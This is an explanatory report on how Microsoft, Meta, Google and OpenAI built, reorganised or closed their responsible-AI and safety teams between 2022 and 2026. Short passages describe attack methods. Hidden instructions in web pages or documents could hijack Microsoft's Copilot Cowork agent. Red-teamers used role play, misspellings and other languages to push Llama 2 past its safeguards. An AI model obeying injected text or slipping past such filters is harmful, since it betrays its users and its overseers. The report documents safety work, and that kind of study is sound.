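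The published rule is weaker than the block the team had proposed. It requires each artist to discover Bing Image Creator and fill in a form, whereas a default block would also protect artists who have never heard of the tool. Microsoft promises only to "limit" the images and does not say by how much. In March 2026 its content policy for the tool banned material such as graphic violence and hate speech but did not mention artists' names or styles.

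A default block would have required a list of living artists, many of whom share their names with other people, and users could still have described a style without naming anyone. Refusing certain names was technically possible, however. 404 Media found that a later version of the tool rejected prompts containing "Julius Caesar" or "Marcus Aurelius" but accepted "Caesar" or "Aurelius" alone. A filter meant for other content probably caused those refusals by accident.

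Microsoft's safety testing of image generators has since become much more elaborate. The company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes the tests for two models that Microsoft built, the second of which it added to Bing Image Creator. Staff tested the first model without safeguards, added filters for prompts and images, and then tried to get harmful images past them. They noticed that a prompt for people on a trampoline could produce images of children even though it hadn't asked for them, and made the filter stricter even though it would then block some harmless images. For the second model, they also checked more than 2,000 images by hand. But the main risks they identified were violence, nudity and child safety, and did not include the imitation of living artists, which was the central concern of the 2022 memo.

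### Where the work went, 2023 to 2026

Microsoft's main answer to criticism of the closure was that more people than ever were working on responsible AI. In May 2023 Crampton put the number at nearly 350, of whom 129 did it full time and the rest as a core part of another job. A year later, Microsoft said in its first annual transparency report that the group had grown to more than 400 in the second half of 2023. More than half now did this work full time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024).

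If these figures are right, the number of full-time staff rose from 129 to more than 200 within months of the team's closure. That increase of more than 70 is many times the seven people Microsoft had laid off, and it is the strongest evidence for the company's claim that it had not abandoned the work. But only Microsoft knows whom it counted. The additional members included existing employees as well as new hires, and the totals don't separate people who advise designers from those who write policy or build testing software.

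*Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, concluded that at most 4% of Microsoft's AI employees worked on responsibility. It assumed that 400 people, many of them part-time, amounted to about 300 full-time jobs, and compared this with an outside estimate that Microsoft had 7,133 AI employees in March 2023. Both numbers are rough, but the comparison is useful because a safety staff can grow and still become a smaller share of the company's AI workforce.

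The governance chapters of the 2025 and 2026 reports describe who does what but don't give a total number of people, so they can't show whether the growth of 2023 continued.

Microsoft kept the Office of Responsible AI and built a larger structure around it. Each major division now has a vice-president accountable for compliance, a lead who manages the work, and "champions" who help product teams day to day, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). A Responsible AI Council of senior executives meets quarterly, and a board committee receives regular reports. Smith leads the council with Kevin Scott, one of the two executives whose demand for speed Montgomery had cited in 2022. Scott's role gives responsible AI staff access to an executive with authority over products, but it also gives a leading advocate of fast releases a part in overseeing the safeguards.

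The Office reviews uses of AI that could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Staff submitted more than 450 such cases between July 2025 and June 2026, out of just over 1,900 since 2019. Over the same twelve months, Microsoft also carried out nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features.

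One of the sensitive cases was Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that can send emails and manage a user's calendar. Reviewers and Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, identified several risks, including hidden instructions in a web page or document that could take control of the agent. The product team made Cowork ask for approval before sending or changing anything, unless the user had already given permission. It also made the agent refuse to evaluate individual employees' performance.

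Microsoft is the only source for these review totals, which do not show how many products changed after review or how many releases the reviewers delayed or refused. In the Cowork case, a review led to particular safeguards, but Microsoft chose which cases to publish.

In 2025 the Office added a programme to advise teams on new capabilities that policy did not yet cover. Microsoft then rewrote the Responsible AI Standard, with contributions from more than 80 employees in over 30 teams. The new version separates the rules for building AI from the rules for using it, and adds requirements for particular situations, such as conversations in which a user might become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Employees answer a few factual questions about a project, and software directs them to the requirements that apply. Specialists then turn those requirements into practical instructions for engineers.

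Much of this resembles what the ethics and society team did, since somebody again explains to product staff how general rules apply to their work. But the new system starts from company rules and, increasingly, from the law. Microsoft analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws while rewriting the Standard, and the European Union's AI Act gives the company's managers a reason to pay for compliance whether or not they care about ethics. The old team had no comparable legal backing when it asked designers to consider harms that no rule yet covered.

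Microsoft has also reduced its public toolkit. In October 2024 its *Responsible innovation* page for software developers still offered the Judgment Call game, harms modelling and the community jury. By May 2026 the company had removed the game and the jury from the page and kept harms modelling, which it now called an "informal framework".

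## Meta's Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI teams, 2022 to 2026

In September 2022, Meta closed Responsible Innovation, a team that examined the possible harms of new products. Microsoft closed its similar ethics and society group six months later. People often confuse Responsible Innovation with Responsible AI, a separate team that Meta founded in 2019 to work on fairness, privacy and transparency in its AI systems. Meta split up Responsible AI in November 2023, as it moved more resources into generative AI.

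### Responsible Innovation, 2018 to 2022

Margaret Stewart, a vice-president at what was then Facebook, set up Responsible Innovation in 2018. The team had about two dozen members, including engineers and ethics experts, according to *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022). It consulted users, academics and outside privacy specialists about new products and changes to existing ones. Stewart wrote in 2021 that the team helped Facebook's staff deal with potential harms to society "in all that we build", so its remit was much wider than AI. Meta disbanded the team about a year later.

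Meta told the Wall Street Journal, which broke the news, that it remained committed to the team's goals. It said most members would move to other roles but did not guarantee everyone a job. Taylor does not name a group that took over the team's reviews, so the commitment is hard to check.

In July 2022 Meta had reported its first fall in revenue since going public a decade earlier, and its shares had lost more than half their value since January. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that teams would shrink and that Meta would have to "get more done with fewer resources". Cost-cutting therefore explains the timing well, but not why Meta chose this team, since two dozen salaries were a tiny expense for a company its size.

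### What Responsible AI helped to build

The best-documented example of Responsible AI's work is its part in changing how Meta delivers housing ads.

Meta's software selects which people in an advertiser's chosen audience see the ad. Whenever there is space for an ad on someone's screen, the eligible ads compete in an automatic auction. The software multiplies each advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as visit a website. It also takes the ad's quality into account, and the ad with the highest total value wins.

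These predictions can steer an ad towards one group even when the advertiser wants to reach everybody. For example, women may show less interest in physics careers because they have fewer role models, as Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) acknowledges. Software that learns from their behaviour may then show them fewer ads for physics jobs.

After a settlement with civil rights organisations in 2019, Meta restricted how advertisers could target ads for housing, jobs and credit. They could no longer select people by age or gender, for instance. But these restrictions did not control what happened in the auction. In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging that its housing ads system discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. Meta settled that month. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build a new system to reduce the disparities,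 according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*

Meta called it the Variance Reduction System and introduced it for US housing ads in January 2023. Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) explains how it works:

1. An ad wins some auctions, and people begin to see it.
2. Once enough people have seen it, the system measures what share of them belongs to each gender and estimated racial or ethnic group. Meta estimates race from surnames and places of residence. It adds random noise to the group totals to protect individuals' privacy.
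3. The system compares these shares with those of the wider audience that could have seen the ad.
4. If the shares differ, it changes the ad's "pacing multiplier", a number that Meta already used to stop campaigns from spending their budgets too fast. This changes the ad's value in later auctions, and so its chance of reaching particular people.
5. It measures the audience again and repeats the adjustment throughout the campaign.

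If women make up half of the eligible audience for an ad for a flat but account for only 35% of its views so far, the system tries to make the ad win more of the auctions that would bring their share closer to half. It does so without receiving any individual's age, gender or estimated race. Meta trained it beforehand through reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which adjustments work.

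Responsible AI worked with others to build this system. Meta credited several dozen people with its work on fairness in ads, including engineers, lawyers and its Civil Rights Team. Miranda Bogen, a policy manager on the Responsible AI team, wrote Meta's public explanation and was the first of nine authors named on the accompanying technical paper.

### Who looks after the ads system now

The settlement required an independent reviewer to check the results regularly. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (July 2023) reported that the reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, had confirmed that the system met the agreed standards. Meta split up Responsible AI four months later, but the checks continued. One covered Guidehouse's reporting period from September to December 2023, which included the split.

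The system was still meeting its targets the following year. For each ad, the reviewer measures the gap between the people who saw it and the people who could have seen it. Roughly, a gap of 10% would mean that women were half of the eligible audience but received only 40% of the views. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for housing ads with at least 300 views between May and August 2024:

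| Measure | Largest gap allowed | Share of ads that had to meet it | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex | 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

This is good evidence that the system lasted longer than the team. The reviewer recalculated Meta's figures and got the same answers, though it had to use totals that Meta supplied. The results also show that the targets were modest, since the racial mix was off by more than 5% for over a third of the ads.

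Meeting the targets does not prove that the system gave more people a fair chance of finding a home. The targets counted views, so ten views by one woman counted as much as one view each by ten women. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined how far the settlement's terms and Meta's system reduced discrimination in practice in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. The targets also covered only housing ads, so meeting them does not show whether Meta extended the system to job and credit ads as planned.

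Court oversight lasted until 27 June 2026, according to the US Department of Justice. The public record does not show clearly which team at Meta maintains the system now, or whether the company has changed it since the oversight ended. During the oversight, Meta was legally required to keep the system working, whatever happened to the people who had helped to design it. Most of Responsible AI's other work had no such protection, so this project's survival is weak evidence about whether the rest survived.

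### The split of November 2023

Before hosting an international summit on AI safety, the British government asked leading companies to describe their policies. Meta (2023) wrote in its submission that "we continue to invest in our Responsible AI Team" to support work on privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency. A database of AI policies dates the submission to 20 October 2023.

Weeks later, Meta split up the team. Most members went to the generative AI group, which Meta had formed that February to develop products. The rest went to the AI infrastructure division, according to Verdict, citing a report in The Information. A spokesperson said Meta would "continue to prioritise and invest in safe and responsible AI development" and that the changes would help it "scale to meet our future needs". Former members would also keep supporting responsible AI work across the company.

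The submission may have been accurate when Meta sent it, since the team still existed, and whoever wrote it may not have known about the planned split. But governments reading it had no reason to expect that the team would be gone before the end of the year. In October Meta said it was investing in a particular team, and outsiders could find out whether that team still existed. In November it promised instead to invest in an activity. Without figures for staff or spending, nobody outside Meta can tell whether it kept that promise.

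There was a practical case for moving the specialists closer to the people who built language models. In its submission, Meta described extensive safety work on Llama 2, which it had released that July. Employees, contractors and outside firms tried to make the model help with crimes, produce hateful material or give unqualified medical and legal advice, using methods such as role play, deliberate misspellings and languages other than English. Meta also tested whether its models could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and reported only "marginal" findings, which it said it had dealt with. In August it entered the model in a public test at the DEF CON hacking conference, where more than 2,500 people looked for faults in several companies' systems.

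All of this happened before the split, so Meta did not need to break up Responsible AI to test its language models. The transfer could still have improved the testing by adding experienced staff. It could also have left less time for systems outside the generative AI group, such as the software that ranks posts and ads. Meta published no figures showing whether either happened.

### The reorganisations of 2025

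In May 2025 Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, split the company's AI work between two teams. One handled products, including the Meta AI assistant and AI features in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The other, AGI Foundations, handled the Llama models and worked on improving their reasoning, multimedia and voice abilities. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Meta's research lab, FAIR, remained separate but gave up one of its teams.

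Meta wanted to release products faster, and it cut no jobs in this reorganisation, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google*. Cox told staff that the new structure would give each organisation "more ownership" and reduce its dependence on other teams. That could help a safety specialist who already worked in one of them, but it could hinder anyone who set common standards across both. The report does not mention where safety staff went.

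About a month later, Zuckerberg reorganised the company's AI work again. He wanted to build "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org* (Goldman, 2025) called the plan a "multibillion-dollar bet". His new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, recruited seven researchers from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic, according to *Meta's New Superintelligence Division* (Jackson, 2025). Alexandr Wang became the division's leader and Meta's chief AI officer. In August Meta split the division into four groups. By January 2026 nearly 30 senior people reported directly to Wang, according to a chart in *Meta Superintelligence Labs* (Mann and Huang, 2026).

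Outsiders cannot trace where Meta's former Responsible AI staff went. Meta said in 2023 which groups they were joining, but it reorganised its AI operations repeatedly in 2025 without saying publicly where those staff ended up. Some may still do the same work under another name, and others may have left.

News reports in 2025 said that Meta was also automating its product risk reviews. In 2026 Meta still described a mandatory company-wide review of new launches, in which teams must show that they have reduced the risks sufficiently, but it did not say how much of the review people carried out. Automation could give reviewers more time for difficult cases, but it could also miss harms that nobody had set up the software to detect, the kind of problem Responsible Innovation had existed to find. Showing that automation or the 2023 split caused a later failure would require knowing who or what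 reviewed the product and what the earlier team would have done differently.

### Who is responsible for model safety in 2026

Meta published clearer rules for its most capable models in April 2026, on the day it announced Muse Spark. Muse Spark was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026). The rules replaced an earlier framework, which Meta had linked to international safety commitments it signed in May 2024.

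Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* puts the chief AI officer, Wang, in charge of all testing and safeguards. A director of alignment and risk, whom the document does not name, runs the work day to day and reports to him. Before Meta adds safeguards to a model, the two of them rate its risk in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI. If they rate the risk as high or critical, Meta may release the model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate.

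The framework is inconsistent about who can approve a release. One passage gives the decision to the chief AI officer "or" the director, while another requires the chief AI officer's approval. In either case, Wang has the stronger position. He leads the laboratory that builds the models, supervises the director and must ensure that the director has enough staff, money and compute. Employees' reports of breaches of the framework go to both of them and to an internal governance group. Meta's board oversees compliance, but the framework does not require it to approve individual models.

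This is more specific than anything Meta said when it split up Responsible AI, because it identifies the posts accountable for a decision. It also means that the executive who stands to gain the most from a successful launch judges whether the model is safe enough.

Meta again has specialised safety teams. In a job advertisement titled *AI Research Scientist*, it seeks people for a Safety Alignment team in its superintelligence division, to develop training methods and data that make models safer. In another advertisement, Meta describes a Safety System and Foundations team, which builds tools for testing models, monitoring them and responding quickly to new risks. A researcher on the division's alignment team says in a profile for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, that he studies how to shape a model's values and character early in its training. These sources do not show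 how many people Meta employs to do safety research, or whether any of them came from Responsible AI.

In June 2026 Meta hired three of the founders of Virtue AI, a company that made security tools for AI, along with some of its staff. Bo Li and Dawn Song were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive in the superintelligence division, and Sanmi Koyejo to the head of FAIR, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). Meta was then working on AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf. The Information's *Inside Meta's Efforts to Ensure Its Upcoming 'Hatch' AI Agent Won't Go Rogue* describes an "extensive effort" to make one of them safe before release.

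The subjects of Meta's testing have also changed. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) reports that Meta tested Muse Spark for weapons risks, cyberattacks, violence, child safety and loss of control. The only bias it mentions is ideological bias, and it does not discuss whether the model treats people differently by race or sex. Meta leaves harms outside the new framework to other safety processes. Someone at the company may well be working on fairness across its products, as Responsible AI did, but the framework does not assign anyone that work.

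## Google's AI principles reviewers, 2024, and what followed

Google's Responsible Innovation team, known internally as RESIN, checked projects against the AI principles the company published in 2018. It was separate from the research groups that Google reorganised after it removed Gebru and Mitchell. Jen Gennai, who helped write the principles, founded the team in 2018, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. By January 2024, when Google split it up, the team had about 30 people and covered all the company's core services.

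### How a review worked

Most reviews began with a request, which any team could make, but reviewers also looked for cases among new research papers and product ideas, according to Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*.

Reviews were mandatory for research papers, Google Cloud's products and customer deals, and projects on sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children, according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report. Two employees said that reviews were otherwise almost entirely voluntary. By the end of 2023, Google was reviewing all its generative AI projects, according to its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023). If so, the rules had become much stricter for chatbots and image generators, though not necessarily for other kinds of AI.

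The reviewers decided which principles applied and then estimated the risk. Google defined risk as the size of a possible harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency, and told reviewers to consider how high the risk would be without safeguards. They also had to consider the harm of not launching. A tool that helps doctors diagnose a disease may raise privacy concerns, for example, but patients would go without its help if it never launched. Reviewers consulted experts on privacy, security and fairness, and used earlier decisions as precedents.

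The reviewers could then approve the project, approve it with conditions or refuse it. Most projects passed if the product team followed the reviewers' suggestions, which often included fairness tests or a model card. In one case, they considered a tool that changes a speaker's lip movements to match a dubbed translation. It helped people learn languages, but people could also use it to make convincing fake videos. The reviewers approved it for research and education only, and Google later offered it to authorised partners.

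Google was stricter with its image generators in 2022. Reviewers saw that pictures of people could be used for deepfakes and pornography, and Google blocked the models from generating people, even in internal tests. Employees who tried the models were disappointed, partly because rival models allowed pictures of people. Researchers then generated 20,000 faces and found that existing software could pick out the photorealistic ones, so Google limited the ban to those. It still withheld one of the models, Imagen, from the public because early tests suggested that it favoured lighter skin and matched professions to gender stereotypes.

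The reviewers had less power over the largest projects. A council of senior executives, which Google called the Advanced Technology Review Council in 2022, had the final say on anything new that might affect several product areas.

Google counted more than 500 reviews in 2023, more than twice the total for 2022. This implies only about 250 reviews in 2022, which is hard to reconcile with Google's mention that year of "thousands" since 2019. Google may have included shorter consultations in the larger figure.

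### The Bard review

The team's best-known case was Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December and began rushing out competing products. Gennai told her team that month it might have to compromise. Google scored products on readiness for release, and still required 100% in areas such as child safety. On fairness, Gennai said, "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something".

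Employees who tested Bard before its release found serious faults. One wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash. Picciano's *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!* quotes a New York Times article saying that two reviewers tried to stop the launch in March 2023. Gennai then changed their document. People who spoke to the newspaper said she removed the recommendation and played down the risks, Communications Today reported.

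Gennai disputed this description. She said that Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers were not supposed to comment on whether to proceed. She also said that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms". She passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with more safeguards and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

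Passing the case upwards fits Google's published process, since a general chatbot could affect many products. Removing the recommendation is harder to justify, because the same process allowed reviewers to refuse a project, and executives deciding on a launch had good reason to want to know that the reviewers opposed it. Gennai may well have added risks to the list, but executives could not tell from a longer list that the reviewers had recommended stopping.

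Google tested Bard with hostile prompts before launch, capped the number of exchanges in a conversation and limited its use of language that could make it seem human. Some employees told Bloomberg that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Others said that managers had told ethics staff not to get in the way of generative AI products.

### The split of January 2024

WIRED was the first to report that Google was breaking up the team. Gennai had left her role as its leader that month, and Sara Tangdall, its lead ethics specialist, had gone to Salesforce. Google moved about 90% of the staff to trust and safety, the department that handles abuse of its services. The other 10%, about three people, stayed in RESIN (Chen, 2024, *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*). There were no reports of layoffs.

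A Google spokesperson, Brian Gabriel, said the change would strengthen and expand responsible AI work by putting it at the centre of the company's established trust and safety programme. But he would not explain how Google would manage RESIN's work, BTW Media reported. The change left employees unsure who would carry out the reviews, and Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* describes doubts among them about Google's commitment to responsible development.

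A reasonable argument for the move was that trust and safety staff see how people misuse products after release, which could help reviewers predict problems. But many of the harms in the principles involve no misuse. A model can give worse answers about one ethnic group even when everyone uses it as intended, and a department built to catch abusers may not look for that.

RESIN's staff moved from the compliance office to trust and safety, but both were in the global affairs division under its president, Kent Walker, so the top of the reporting line hardly changed. The staff lost a leader whose only job was to run principles reviews, and most of them no longer worked in a team devoted to those reviews.

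Google had already begun to distribute the reviews across the company. In its 2023 update, it described building them into its general system for managing business risks, while divisions such as Cloud developed their own reviews. A year earlier, Google's *Responsible AI*, a post looking back at 2022, had called "a formalized governance structure" necessary to put the principles into practice. Distributing the reviews is compatible with that statement if each division has clear rules and someone with the authority to enforce them.

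One anonymous former employee thought the reviews had become worse. In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, the source said that after the compliance office and trust and safety absorbed the team, reviewers stopped asking how a model might affect users and asked about "the business risk on us" instead. Google dismissed the account as old claims from one person. Its own 2022 report gives the account limited support. According to the report, reviewers had adopted some of the company's methods for managing business risk, but still defined risk by the harm to people and the environment.

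The same source also criticised the earlier system. Staff assigned reviews through an online form with no deadlines or alerts, the source said, and many reviewers had no technical background. Product teams could refuse reviewers' requests to run tests. If that is accurate, RESIN needed reform, and a reorganisation could have helped.

In February 2024 the Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2024) argued that Google had not successfully implemented its AI principles. The group's examples included Google connecting Bard to users' Gmail and Google Drive accounts in September 2023, when RESIN was still intact.

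Weeks after the split, Google had to stop Gemini from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained that Google had tuned it to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Google had in effect overcorrected for the kind of bias found in Imagen in 2022. It is unclear whether the break-up of the review team contributed, because the tuning may have come first and Raghavan did not say in his explanation who reviewed the feature.

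### Responsible AI research moves to DeepMind

Google also moved its responsible AI researchers. When it merged Google Brain with DeepMind, its London-based AI laboratory, in April 2023, it kept responsible AI out of the merger and assigned it, among other subjects, to a research unit linked to the executive James Manyika (Fortune, 2023). A year later, Pichai placed responsible AI teams from across the business under Google DeepMind, together with the people building Google's models, according to MediaPost's *Google Consolidates Teams To Accelerate AI In Products*. In Google's *Building for our AI future*, he told staff that the wider reorganisation would "simplify decisions" and help them work faster.

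Researchers who work alongside the model builders can influence a model during training, which RESIN's reviewers often could not do. Products built on a safer model still need review for each use, because the same model may be harmless when it summarises a document and dangerous when it gives medical advice.

Google (2024) described its approach as a lifecycle with four phases: Research, Design, Govern and Share. The phases indicate when Google considers a risk. To tell who can stop a launch, outsiders need the names of the groups involved and the limits of their authority, which Google had published for its earlier three-tier process.

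Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 but did not publish a report on its safety tests until weeks later. An AI governance expert called the report "meager" and "worrisome", according to Kahn and Nolan (2025) in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*.

### The revised principles of 2025

In February 2025 Google replaced the principles that RESIN was set up to apply. The old version ruled out four kinds of applications: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. The new version has three broad principles, on bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration, and no list of banned applications. Under the second principle, Google promises "appropriate human oversight", safety research, testing and safeguards, as reproduced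 in principles.design's *Google AI Principles*.

Reviewers can enforce a ban more easily than a promise to be responsible. Under the old rules, a junior reviewer could tell a vice-president that a project was a weapon and that Google did not build weapons. Now the reviewer has to argue that the oversight or safeguards are not "appropriate", and the vice-president can disagree.

The old bans also required judgement. In 2022 the reviewers were still working out what counted as unacceptable surveillance. They considered a technology's purpose, its users and the safeguards that could limit harm, and consulted outside experts on human rights. They used this approach to approve Dynamic World, a satellite dataset that tracks land use. Google had always warned that the list of banned applications "may evolve". Even so, reviewers lost a public commitment they could cite against a project, and some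 of the value of the precedents they had built around it.

### The testers leave DeepMind in 2026

On 5 August 2026, Google announced new leadership for DeepMind in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, became chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of efforts to deliver results faster. Google was concentrating its AI leadership in California to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

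Later that month, news reports said that DeepMind's responsibility team, with about 90 people, would move to global affairs in early September. The team assesses Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that some people inside Google feared the team would become less independent and less able to find dangers in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that they worried about losing access.

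The move could make it harder for testers to get early versions of a model and help from the engineers who trained it, since both are easier to get from colleagues in the same laboratory. Its effect on their independence is less clear. In global affairs, the testers no longer answer to the executives who want to release Gemini, which could make it easier to report bad news. But the division also handles lobbying and public policy, so its managers have their own reasons to care how a finding will look to governments.

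The move also reversed part of the 2024 reorganisation, which had brought responsible AI staff closer to the model builders. It put the testers in the division that RESIN was in when Google split that team up.

Outsiders know roughly how many people assess Gemini's most serious risks and which division employs them. It is much harder to tell who now checks a new feature in YouTube or Google Photos for unfair bias, or whether that person can refuse to approve it. In 2023, RESIN would have done this check if the product team had asked for a review. Trust and safety and the product divisions may still do this work, but Google declined to explain the arrangement when it split RESIN, and its later reorganisations have made the work harder to trace.

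## OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and promised a fifth of its secured computing power to the problem. Nobody had yet built such systems, whereas Google's reviewers and Microsoft's ethics staff worked mostly on products that their companies were about to release. In May 2024 both of the Superalignment team's leaders left, and OpenAI closed the team.

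### What OpenAI announced

Companies usually teach a chatbot to behave well through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare several answers to the same question, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the team's best-known paper, gives the example of a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code. People could not reliably judge whether the code was safe to run, so they could not give the model useful feedback.

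OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said that superintelligence "could arrive this decade" and might lead to human extinction, and that OpenAI had no way to steer it. The company planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and then use vast amounts of compute to have it do the rest of the work.

The first automated researcher would have to be trustworthy, so OpenAI planned to develop a training method for tasks that people find hard to judge, partly by using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems. It would then search the resulting model for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in its internal workings. Finally, researchers would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether their methods could detect the misalignment.

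OpenAI gave itself four years, until July 2027, to solve "the core technical challenges", but admitted that it might fail. It required any solution to come with evidence that would convince other machine learning and safety researchers.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Leike said most of his previous team had joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Other OpenAI staff would continue working on the safety of existing models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, bias and disinformation. The announcement assigned Superalignment a research problem but gave it no role in deciding which models OpenAI released.

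### What "20% of compute" meant

OpenAI worded its compute promise in two ways in the announcement. At the top, it said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we’ve secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment".

The phrase "secured to date" limited the promise to computing power that OpenAI owned or had arranged to use by July 2023. Many readers missed this limit. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, told its newsletter subscribers that the team was "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute", and the South China Morning Post described the share as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. Even Leike left out the limit when he wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

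OpenAI also never explained how to calculate the 20% over the four years, according to one person familiar with the team's work who spoke to Jeremy Kahn of Fortune. It could have meant 20% in each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team was never told which was meant.

The table uses an invented example to show how much the choice of reading affects the number of chips available for superintelligence alignment. In the example, OpenAI had secured 1,000 chips by July 2023 and then doubled its supply every year.

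| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 chips every year | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| 5% of the 2023 chips every year | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| 1% of the 2023 chips for three years, then 17% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 170 | 200 |
| 20% of all chips, including new ones | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,000 |

The most generous reading is worth fifteen times as much as the least generous. Under the third reading, OpenAI could also have given the researchers almost nothing until July 2026 without breaking its promise.

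OpenAI also did not promise the compute to the Superalignment team alone. It called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute, so other groups' experiments on the same problem could count towards the total. People who joined Superalignment had reason to expect most of the compute, but the wording did not guarantee them any particular share.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

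In a December 2023 paper, the team (Burns et al.) tested whether a weak supervisor could bring out the full abilities of a stronger model. No superhuman model was available for people to supervise, so the team used a small language model in place of the people and a large one in place of the superhuman model. All the models were from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took roughly ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest.

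For each task, the experiment had three steps:

1. Train the small model on correct answers, then let it label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. Train the large model on those imperfect labels. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. This gives the strong ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model can do.

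Burns and colleagues hoped the large model would not simply copy its teacher's mistakes, because it had already learned a great deal from its original training text. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably has some internal grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. The weak labels may therefore only need to indicate which task the model should do, without teaching it how.

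They measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak performance)

Suppose the small model answers 60% of questions correctly and the large one, trained on correct answers, gets 90%, a gap of 30 percentage points. If the large model scores 75% after learning from the small model's labels, it has recovered 15 of those 30 points, and the PGR is 0.5. At 84%, the PGR would be 0.8. A large model that copied the small model exactly, including its errors, would score 60%, for a PGR of zero.

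The team tested this on 22 sets of language questions, on chess puzzles, and on the answer comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The large model almost always outperformed its teacher, but the margin varied widely.

| Task | PGR from weak labels alone | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
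| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, but sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Training through models of intermediate size |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the task, without labels |

Ordinary training penalises the large student model whenever it departs from the teacher's label. In the method that worked best on language questions, Burns and colleagues added a second term that reinforced the student's confidence in its own prediction, even when it differed from the teacher's label. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. On some data sets it had little effect or lowered performance, particularly when the two models were similar in size.

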